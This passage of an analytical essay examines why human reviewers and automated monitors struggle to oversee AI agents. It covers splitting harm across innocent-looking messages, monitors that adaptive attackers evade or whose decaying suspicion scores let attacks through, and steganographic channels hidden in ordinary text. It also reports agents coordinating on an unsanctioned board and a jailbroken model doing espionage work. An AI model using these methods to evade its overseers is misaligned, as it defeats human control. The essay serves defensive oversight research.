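Computing professionals did slightly worse than other participants in Li and colleagues' study. With the disclaimer, 6.8% of them noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that professionals judged the quality of the agent's output but assumed that the agent had worked properly.

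The overall gap is small enough to be chance, since the disclaimer group had only 69 professionals. The difference by education is less likely to be chance. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. But the medical and coding tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds, so the more educated participants may have faced attacks that were harder to notice. The study gives good reason to doubt that technical experts are safe reviewers, but only weak evidence that they are worse than other people.

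In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers with more expertise fixed more of the faults that automatic checks missed. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a silent fault that passed the checks, and in two it failed the checks with a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome (39%). Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

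The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The programmers were looking for a fault in the code itself, where knowing more about code helps. In most of Li and colleagues' tasks, the trouble began with something the agent had read, and someone who knows a lot about software may still not wonder where a recommendation came from. Both comparisons also involve few people. Only six of the programmers were beginners and seven were advanced.

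### Checking the wrong thing

The programmers who missed a silent fault had mostly tried to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent fault |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a recorded outcome | 71 |
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
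| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, for a total of 28. A reviewer in a relay only has to refuse a bad message, so the more relevant figure is the 32 faults (about 45%) that somebody recognised or fixed.

The largest loss came from checks that could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Some participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, but neither was likely to reveal the problem. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero. That test takes seconds, but participants had to think of refunds to try it. In five other cases, participants had evidence of the fault on their screens and misread it.

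In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault survived, participants still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore could not rely on reviewers to pass difficult messages to somebody else, because they would often not recognise which ones were difficult.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent on the repair, but careful review is still slow. Most approval prompts concern something smaller than a whole function, but reviewing 200 prompts a day for even one minute each would take more than three hours.

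People did better with practice and feedback. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as much as before but targeted their checks better. Part of the improvement may come from knowing that faults were common, which they aren't in ordinary work. Participants also fixed 75% of one kind of fault but only 8% of another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

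### Showing reviewers more of the work

One response is to show reviewers more clearly how the agent reached its result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays a running record of its steps, called a trace, with explanations and screenshots.

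The first study used the ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the participants in those six attempts noticed this, and none of them found the correct answer. Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

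In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations suggest that the type of summary also mattered. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the agent's plan, which can look sensible even when one step was badly executed.

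The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new display built around requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two of which were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

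The new display did make people faster. Those who correctly rejected an answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271. It also made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 before. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, but greater confidence without a better catch rate is a bad result for a relay.

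The display's design may explain this. The researchers wrote its labels by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent had recorded it as complete, even if it wasn't. The display therefore repeated the agent's mistakes in a tidier form. A display that checked the requirements independently might do better, but it would be partly an automated reviewer.

### Is checking easier than producing?

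A common reply is that a reviewer doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, because checking work is easier than producing it. This is true for some work. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. Computer-checked proofs are similar, since a program can verify each step of an argument that few people could have found.

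Cook's example works because the test takes little effort and doesn't depend on trusting whoever supplied the answer. A reviewer can check some of an agent's messages this way, for example by adding up an invoice again or comparing an email address with the one in the company's records. The refund fault was also easy to expose by testing, but the programmer first had to work out which test to run. Choosing the test requires much of the understanding that went into the work, and most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fell short at this step.

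Checking something can be harder than producing it, even in mathematics. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. A reviewer can avoid the hardest cases by refusing any program too complicated to understand. This is safe, but it raises the false alarm rate, because much useful software is too complicated for one person to understand.

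In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, prominent alignment researcher Jan Leike accepts that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Encryption, for example, is much easier to apply than to break. But Leike argues that what matters is whether checking is easier for the tasks people care about, and claims that it is for academic research, including AI safety research. That could be right without being much help to a human relay who approves each message, because other researchers can spend weeks on a paper and repeat its experiments, while an approval prompt usually gets one person's attention for a few seconds.

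A reviewer also has to rule out every harmful side effect, whereas in Cook's example it is enough to confirm that the two prime factors are correct, because they do nothing else. A script can install the right software and also steal a password, and testing whether it installed the software reveals little about whether it did something more.

Checking loses its advantage especially when the effects are delayed, hidden or outside the reviewer's field. If a deleted file matters only at the end of the year, no test on the day of approval will show that someone needed it. If a build command reads a login key, the finished program may still work perfectly, so testing it may not reveal the problem. A finance manager who has to approve a database change may need to learn a good deal about databases before knowing what to ask. It is then often easier to have a specialist do the work, or to approve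 it on trust.

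## Harm divided among messages that each look acceptable

A reviewer can understand all of a message and still have no way of knowing whether to approve it, because whether it does harm may depend on what the agent did earlier.

### Two histories that end in the same message

Suppose a company will let an outside auditor see either a list of its suppliers and their numbers or a table of payments by supplier number, but not both, because together they would show what each supplier received. The agent now asks to email the auditor the table. This would be acceptable if the agent had sent the auditor nothing else, but not if it had sent the list last week.

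The email and its attachment are identical in both histories. In the first history the email is harmless, and in the second it completes the disclosure that the company wanted to prevent. A reviewer who judges by the email alone must either approve it in both cases and miss the disclosure in the second, or refuse it in both and raise a false alarm in the first.

A cleverer or more careful reviewer would do no better, because the email contains nothing more to find. Guessing doesn't help either, because a reviewer who refuses such emails with probability q refuses a share q of both the harmful and the harmless ones.

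The company could forbid payment tables altogether, but then the auditor would never get one. The argument also applies only where the harmful message and the harmless one are the same, and many harmful messages look suspicious on their own. Harm from an honest mistake would be divided among acceptable-looking messages only by accident, but an agent with aims of its own, or an attacker who has hijacked one, could divide it deliberately.

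Hossain and colleagues call a violation "local" if a reviewer can recognise it from the proposed action and its details alone. Emailing the invoice data to a competitor would be local. A violation is "cumulative" if the reviewer can recognise it only by relating the action to earlier events or to the origin of a file. Their invoice case is cumulative because the email looks fine until someone connects report.csv with the raw rows. A reviewer has a better chance of catching this than the payment table, since they might notice the rows if they opened the file. But they would also have to remember that the user had allowed only totals.

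History can also make an action legitimate. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The request doesn't give a name or an amount, so the agent has to look them up in the list of transactions. If the agent then asks for approval to send $80 to a stranger, only that list shows whether this is the refund or a theft.

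Remembering every message would be enough in the payment example, because the list of suppliers went out as an email that somebody approved. But in the invoice example, the agent copied the rows from one file to another inside its own workspace, and many relays would never show that step to anyone. In that case, the reviewer needs a record of what the agent did as well as what it sent.

### Four prompts for the same decision

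The obvious remedy is to show reviewers the agent's history. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 unpaid volunteers equally among four types of prompt, and the group with the ordinary prompt caught 45% of harmful proposals. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals involving email, shared documents or purchasing, half of which broke the user's rules. Some proposals came at the end of 12 steps of work.

The ordinary prompt gave a short description of the action. A second version gave its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The last version contained the same facts as the third, but arranged them around the result. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. It left the reviewer to decide whether this broke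 the rules.

| Prompt | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the full log instead of a short description, which reduced harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Stating the combined consequence reduced them by another 8.3 points.

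That last difference is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimated it at −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8) after adjusting for task type, task length and differences among people. So the statement might prevent almost 20 approvals per 100 harmful requests or cause about four more. Reviewers may also have become slightly more reluctant to approve anything, since they approved two fewer of the 120 harmless proposals than people with the log did.

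The statement seemed to help with both kinds of violation. Approvals of cumulative violations fell from 29 of 80 with the log to 22 of 80 with the statement, and approvals of local violations fell from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40. Even when the violation was evident from the action itself, people with all the relevant facts still approved about a fifth of the harmful proposals.

The statement did not reduce approvals of violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain that runs through several files. That is plausible, but people with the log already did better on these cases than on the rest, so there was less room for improvement. With only 30 decisions per group, chance could also have hidden a moderate effect.

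These catch rates would probably be lower at work, where harmful proposals are rarer and a developer on their two-hundredth prompt of the day is unlikely to spend 39 seconds reading a log.

### A monitor that tracks where files came from

The study gave people correct statements of the consequence. In a real relay, something would have to work out the consequence first, and the reviewer would never see any consequence it missed. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this by tracking each file's lineage, meaning what the agent derived it from. The method comes from information-flow control, a general defence that restricts where sensitive data may go.

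When the agent reads some files and writes a new one, the monitor records those files and their ancestors as ancestors of the new file, even though the agent may not have copied every part of them. So report.csv has the raw invoice rows among its ancestors, and so does any later file made from report.csv. Renaming the file doesn't remove them. When the agent proposes to send a file, the monitor works out the combined effect, compares it with the user's rules, and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

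A monitor that checked only which data a file came from would block legitimate totals, because they also come from raw invoice rows. To apply a rule such as "summary totals only", the monitor also has to check how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor as an automatic gate that blocks violations and unknowns without asking anyone. They used two small language models as agents:

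| Agent | Gate | Attacked runs with a harmful effect | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

For each agent, the gate prevented about nine in ten harmful effects and lost four of 120 harmless runs. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the work, but at that rate a company running 10,000 harmless tasks a week would lose about 330.

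In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It flagged 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier events, it flagged only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. This is close to a direct measurement of how well review works without memory. Those 16 actions were presumably suspicious on their own.

The gate is weaker against an attacker who adapts to it. When Hossain and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks that they had adapted to the monitor, it detected 60 of the 80 cumulative violations, and harmful effects occurred in 12 of 120 runs instead of 6. An attacker who could keep adjusting during the test might do better. The gate also works less well when part of the record is missing. The monitor then detected 51 of 80 violations, and the agent completed only 77% of its harmless runs because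 the gate blocks whatever it cannot assess. Companies whose agents use many outside services may often have incomplete records. The tests also used variations of only 24 attack scenarios, so they were less varied than their number implies.

If the monitor only informs a reviewer who makes the final decision, the two together would probably stop fewer cumulative violations than the monitor acting alone as a gate. The monitor recognises 86% of these violations, and volunteers given a correct statement refused 72.5% of the time. If people caught nothing without a statement, the pair would stop about 63%. People would catch some of the rest, but probably not enough to make up the difference. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending reviewers the unknown cases, with a note of what evidence is missing, so that people decide where the monitor has no answer to overrule.

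Other monitors with a memory also perform well. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, uses a language model to turn the user's request into a rule about which sequences of actions are permitted. It writes the rule before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. In the refund example, the agent would have to list the transactions first, and could then pay only a person and an amount that appear among last week's transactions.

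Tiffany and colleagues checked whether each rule left any opening for an attacker with complete control of the agent. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, and 62–85% on a set of longer tasks, where they excluded about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools did. Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it. But a vague request produces a loose rule, and Sapien has no basis for blocking an action when the user asks for the wrong thing.

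*Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that works out what a command does from the operating system operations it triggers. This would help with a script that nobody has read. In two tests, the monitor caught every violation with a false alarm rate of 2.3–5.0%, but these figures cover only runs whose actions it could represent.

### People who divide a project

A user with a harmful plan can also split it into requests that each look ordinary, and neither the model nor a reviewer learns how the requests fit together.

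The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks without the full context and told it that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the attackers stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

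Claude's training to refuse harmful requests was the safeguard that failed here. Only the attackers reviewed its work, so this wasn't a test of an independent human relay. But an outsider who saw the same tasks one at a time would also have lacked the context. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than anyone could have read them. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers found evidence of task splitting in criminals' records, so criminals as well as governments use the practice.

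Sometimes the evidence of harm lies entirely outside the conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the company made money from it. A reviewer could have read many of these messages without recognising the fraud, because the fraud depended on what the apps told their customers.

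### How databases and banks add things up

Database managers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Suppose a company's database gives out totals but never an individual salary. Someone asks for the total pay of a 30-person department, and then for the total without the director. Each answer covers at least 29 people, but subtracting one from the other gives the director's salary.

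Refusing the second question helps only if the system keeps a record of the first. Even then, a refusal can reveal something about the data, much as an agent learns from a reviewer's refusals.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, takes a different approach. The database adds random noise to each answer so that no single person's record can affect it much. Formally, a method M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers:

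Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With an ε of 0.1, one person's record can make any particular answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The ε values of separate answers add up, so twenty such answers have a combined ε of up to 2, and one person's record can make a particular set of twenty answers up to about 7.4 times as likely. More refined methods can give a lower total, but it still grows with the number of answers. The manager can therefore set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering when it is reached.

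A relay could copy the idea of a budget, for instance by limiting how many customer records an agent may send to one recipient in a month. This would work for harms that accumulate steadily, but not for the auditor's payment table. The table and the list of suppliers each disclose nothing forbidden, so each would add zero to the total, even though together they reveal everything the company wanted to hide.

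Banks face a simpler version of this problem. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it must add up transactions made on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. Deliberately dividing a deposit to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was earned legally. The limit applies to a person's total for the day instead of to each transaction. A relay could likewise track the total that reaches each recipient across all messages.

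But a perfect record of deposits doesn't always reveal their purpose. A shop that takes in $9,000 in cash each day may make the same deposits as someone dividing up a larger sum. To tell them apart, the bank has to know something about the customer's business.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Does Not Compose* that if everything a monitor sees during an entire run, including anything it recalls from earlier, is equally probable in an attack and in harmless work, its catch rate must equal its false alarm rate, however capable it is. The payment table showed this for a reviewer who sees one message, and the theorem extends it to a monitor that sees all of them. Remembering the same observations for longer doesn't help, because the monitor needs further evidence that differs between the two cases, such as the shop's sales records.

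A monitor can also lower its risk score for an agent too soon. In one experiment by Wu, Jia and colleagues, a monitor gave an agent a score of 0.8 after a warning sign and cut the score by 30% in each round without another. It blocked risky actions while the score was at least 0.5. Every attack failed after one round without a warning sign, when the score was 0.56, but 97% succeeded after two, when it had fallen to 0.39. How long an attacker must wait depends only on the size of the warning, the threshold and the rate of decay, so a longer run doesn't give the defender more protection.

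A score that never fell stopped every attack in the same test. But the monitor had no way to clear an agent of suspicion, and in a test of legitimate work with a permanent warning, the agent never completed a full list of tasks. Someone has to be able to examine and remove the warning, so a human decision is needed again.

### What a longer memory costs

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took more than twice as long per decision with the full log as with the short description. At the median times, 200 approvals a day would take about 54 minutes with the short description, 2 hours and 9 minutes with the log, and 1 hour and 51 minutes with the combined consequence. The volunteers rated their workload at 43 or 44 out of 100 with the two detailed prompts, compared with 27 with the short description. If more demanding reading tires people sooner, some of the benefit of the detailed prompts would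 disappear over a working day.

The log in the study covered at most 12 steps. Comparing each new message with every earlier one takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n messages, which is 66 for 12 messages and 19,900 for 200. No reviewer could make that many, so on a long project they have to rely on a summary or a monitor to keep track of earlier messages. The lineage monitor typically took 24 milliseconds per check, but the reviewer has to trust its account. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could make people less careful. They recommend linking every claim to the recorded events and showing any gaps, but they haven't tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong summary.

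A longer memory also requires storing data that people would rather have deleted. Some companies use AI models under "zero data retention", an agreement that the developer won't keep their requests or the model's answers. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping both for 30 days for its most capable models, even for companies with such agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that its systems can detect some attacks only by analysing many requests together. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as after an automatic warning, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

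Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and feared losing business if competitors didn't follow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Some have rules about who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports, and adding another company that stores their data can mean notifying all of their own customers.

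Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers a compromise in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search a recent period for signs of serious misuse. Any warnings go to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything. This suits a bank whose login details have been stolen. It is less reassuring when the customer is the offender, because the staff who receive the warning may be the people responsible for the misuse.

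OpenAI wants to avoid keeping any of its customers' content. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it acknowledges that its existing safeguards for these customers assess each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may appear only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. Because this signal reveals less about the customer, a human investigator has less information for deciding whether a warning is false.

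A company that runs its own relay faces a smaller version of the same choice. A reviewer judging the email to the auditor needs to know that report.csv came from the raw invoice rows, but may not need to see the rows. A record of each file's origins could therefore hold much less confidential material than a full transcript. It would still show which files the agent had opened and whom it had written to, so the company would have to decide who may read it and for how long.

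## Information hidden in ordinary-looking messages

A full record of an agent's past messages helps only if the reviewer can see what each message contains. An email to the auditor might give the correct totals in polite sentences and also carry a supplier's bank details that no reader would notice. Hiding a message inside another that looks ordinary is called steganography. It is harder for a reviewer to spot than encryption, which makes a message unreadable but leaves scrambled text that the reviewer can see and refuse.

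### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, illustrated the difficulty with a story about a prison. Two accomplices are about to be locked in cells far apart, and the warden's staff will carry all their letters. The warden suspects that they want to plan an escape, so he passes on a letter only if he can read all of it and finds it harmless. The prisoners accept these terms because the alternative is no contact. They then have to plan the escape in letters that the warden has read and approved.

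The warden is a human message relay. Even if he never tires, understands every word and remembers every earlier letter, he can still fail, because the plan is hidden in a part of the letter that he doesn't know how to read.

Simmons's warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one prisoner with a forgery. The prisoners therefore need proof of who wrote each letter, and they can hide information in that proof. Simmons later summarised the result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. The prisoners can use some of the proof's bits for a hidden message instead (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). The visible text stays the same, but forgery gets easier. Using 12 of 32 bits this way, for instance, would raise a forger's chance of guessing the proof from one in 4.3 billion to about one in a million. Simmons also found that, under quite reasonable conditions,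 detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

A warden can also reword the letters. During the Second World War, censors in the US post office rephrased telegrams in case the exact wording carried a hidden meaning. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Rewording can destroy a hidden message that the censor never found, which reading alone cannot do. But it takes time and is risky for contracts or computer code, where a small change in wording can change what the message does.

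### What one letter can reveal

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well altered letters blend in with ordinary ones. Let C(x) be the probability that an ordinary writer sends the letter x, and S(x) the probability that someone hiding a message sends it. The relative entropy between the two is

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) × log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

where the sum runs over all letters that an ordinary writer might send. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Cachin called the hiding ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε.

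This puts a limit on the warden. Suppose he never raises a false alarm, so he passes every letter that an ordinary writer might send. His miss rate is then at least the total of S(x) over those letters, and

log₂(miss rate) ≥ log₂ Σ C(x) × [S(x) / C(x)] ≥ Σ C(x) × log₂ [S(x) / C(x)] = −D(C‖S) ≥ −ε

The second step uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The miss rate is therefore at least 2^(−ε). If ε is 0.1 bit, the warden misses at least 93% of altered letters, however intelligent he is and however much time he has.

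The warden can catch slightly more letters if he accepts some false alarms. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, his catch rate can exceed his false alarm rate by at most √(ε × ln 2 / 2), which is about 19 percentage points when ε is 0.1. In Hossain and colleagues' test with an ordinary prompt, volunteers had a false alarm rate of about 8%. A warden with the same rate could catch at most about 27% of these letters.

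If ε is zero, altered letters are exactly as probable as ordinary ones, and the warden can only guess, as with the auditor's payment table. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that hiding messages this well is possible if the ordinary text comes from a source with limited memory, where each symbol depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. It also proves that the hider must assume something about the source. This used to be a serious obstacle because nobody can write down the probability of every letter a prisoner might send, but a language model calculates probabilities for its own text as it writes.

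Language models have changed research on hiding messages in text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists 148 methods of hiding messages and 60 countermeasures, and describes a move from rules of thumb to provable security. These totals don't show which side is ahead, because one good countermeasure might defeat many methods. The move towards proofs is a bigger problem for a reviewer, because closer reading can't overcome a mathematical limit on what can be detected.

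### What a hundred letters can reveal

The warden's position improves if the prisoners keep writing. Relative entropies add up for independent letters, so 100 letters at 0.1 bit each total 10 bits. The lower limit on the warden's miss rate for the whole series is then 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. The limit therefore no longer rules out reliable detection, but his actual miss rate could be much higher.

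Suppose ordinary letters mention the weather half the time, and letters with something hidden in them mention it 68% of the time, a difference of 0.1 bit. A warden can't tell from one letter, however closely he reads it, whether it hides anything. If he insists on never raising a false alarm, he can never object to a single mention of the weather. But he can learn more by counting mentions across many letters. In 100 letters, he should expect about 50 mentions from an honest writer and about 68 from the prisoners. If he objects whenever he counts 60 or more, he will wrongly accuse about 3% of honest writers and miss about 4% of guilty ones.

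To do this, the warden has to know that the ordinary rate is 50%. A prison might learn it from years of other people's letters. It is harder for a company to learn what its agent's emails look like when nothing is hidden in them, because the wording changes with the task, the instructions and each new version of the model. The company could collect thousands of the agent's past emails, but if the agent had been hiding things from the start, those emails would make the altered style look normal. Comparing the emails with text from a different model could avoid this problem, but two models also differ in style for innocent reasons.

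The warden also has to think of counting mentions of the weather. If he instead checks 1,000 features, each with a 3% chance of looking odd in honest letters, he should expect about 30 false alarms. He would then need a stricter test, and probably more letters.

When the secret is short, the warden may not have a series of altered messages to analyze. If the agent alters one email out of 100, the total statistical difference from normal email is still at most 0.1 bit, and a warden who never raises a false alarm misses it at least 93% of the time. Statistical tests are better at exposing a regularly used channel than a single theft.

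### A recipient who can read it

Hidden information does no harm until it reaches somebody who can decode it and wants to. If the agent hides bank details in the email to the auditor, but the auditor is honest and never looks for them, the company has lost nothing yet. In Lampson's confinement problem, the leaky program could reach a willing recipient because its owner was entitled to receive the bill.

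The reviewer should consider who will be able to see the message, which is usually easier to judge than whether its wording is innocent. An email to one known auditor has few possible readers, but anyone can read a public web page or published code, and the agent doesn't need to know who they are. A file that stays inside the company might also carry hidden information if another agent, or the same agent in a later session, will read it. If the auditor uses an AI agent to read incoming email, the company may know much less about the real recipient than it thinks.

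The two sides also need a shared way to read the hidden part. People usually have to agree on one beforehand, and a relay that had watched all their earlier contact might notice them doing so. It could be harder to prevent two copies of the same model from sharing a method, because they have identical training and might choose the same one independently.

### How much fits into an answer

The other thing a hidden message needs is room. To pass on one of k possible secrets, an agent must have at least k different messages to choose from. An answer with k options can therefore hide at most log₂ k bits:

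| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Most it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight suppliers | 8 | 3 bits |
| A date in a given year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| An amount up to $10,000, to the cent | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 20 sentences, each with ten natural wordings | 10²⁰ | 66.4 bits |

A random password of eight keyboard characters takes about 53 bits. If each sentence can be worded ten ways, one email of 20 sentences has room for the password, while an agent limited to yes or no would need at least 53 answers. Ten wordings per sentence is only an illustration, but free prose can clearly carry far more information than a choice from a short list, and a large attachment can carry far more than prose.

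The real capacity may be lower than log₂ k. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* shows that, for the limited-memory sources it studies, the most information that perfectly hidden writing can carry approaches the Shannon entropy of ordinary messages, a measure of how unpredictable they are. If the ordinary answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time, the answer can hide at most about 0.47 bits instead of 1.

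If the company can check the answer, the agent has even less freedom. Suppose the email to the auditor is a fixed template with a space for each total, and the company's accounting software recalculates every total before the email goes out. Only one email is then correct, so the agent can't hide anything in it without making a mistake that the software would catch. The most dangerous questions for hidden information are those with several equally good answers, because nobody can call the agent's choice among them wrong.

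The cap also holds only if the agent can vary nothing except its choice of yes or no. An agent that can also stay silent has three options, which raises the cap from 1 bit to about 1.6. If it can choose when to answer, it can send still more information, so a strict relay would have to release answers on a fixed schedule. The cap also applies to each answer separately, so an agent that gives 200 yes-or-no answers a day could in principle send out 200 bits, enough for three such passwords. As with the cumulative violations described earlier, a company has to limit the total.

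Restricting an agent to narrow answers makes it much less useful. An agent that can only answer yes or no can tell a finance manager that the invoices don't match, but it can't explain which supplier charged twice or draft a letter asking for the money back. A coding agent can hardly write a new program by choosing from a list. Much of the value of these systems comes from producing long, varied text that nobody could have specified in advance, but such text also gives them room to hide information. The restriction is easiest to accept for tasks that were already narrow, such as approving an expense claim or sorting a support request.

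The visible answer can also cause harm, even in a narrow format. If a hospital asks an agent whether a software update is safe to install, a false "yes" carries at most one bit of information but could shut down the hospital's computers.

### What current models can do, and what anyone has seen them do

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models can pass short hidden messages under favourable conditions but can rarely hide a whole chain of reasoning. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* found that models failed to get short messages past a monitor under standard conditions, but could succeed with help, such as an encoding agreed in advance. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models readily learn to pass hidden messages, but that hidden reasoning takes much more training and often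 doesn't appear. It did appear when the visible task was especially convenient for hiding information.

For a relay, the ability to pass hidden messages matters most, because an agent can send a stolen password without further reasoning. Hidden reasoning would matter more for a long plan. If the agent has to work out the plan in readable notes, a monitor with access to them has another chance to notice it. Anthropic tested for hidden reasoning in Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, using a method much like the telegram censors'. It replaced the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems just as well, so in that subject it did not seem to depend on anything hidden in the exact wording. This is reassuring about the model's notes, but the test did not cover the messages it sends to other people.

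Developers have released stronger models since these tests. Schulz and colleagues also used an AI model as the monitor, so their results don't show how often a person would notice the hidden information. *NEST* (2026) reports rare cases, under 1%, in which GPT-5.2 may have refused an instruction to hide information while also following it, so a refusal isn't complete protection either.

Except in Anthropic's paraphrase test, the researchers told or trained the models to hide something. There is much less evidence that models do this unprompted in real work. Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, during the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents coordinated in readable words on an unsanctioned message board, where no reviewer was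 approving messages.

The lack of observed cases is weaker evidence than for most kinds of misbehaviour, because the better an agent hides a message, the less likely anyone is to find it. Training could also make the problem worse. According to Schulz and colleagues, models in earlier experiments learned to hide messages through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for output a monitor accepted. A developer who used reviewers' refusals to train an agent's next version might create the same incentive, and the falling number of refusals would look like an improvement.

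## Persuasion of the reviewer by the agent

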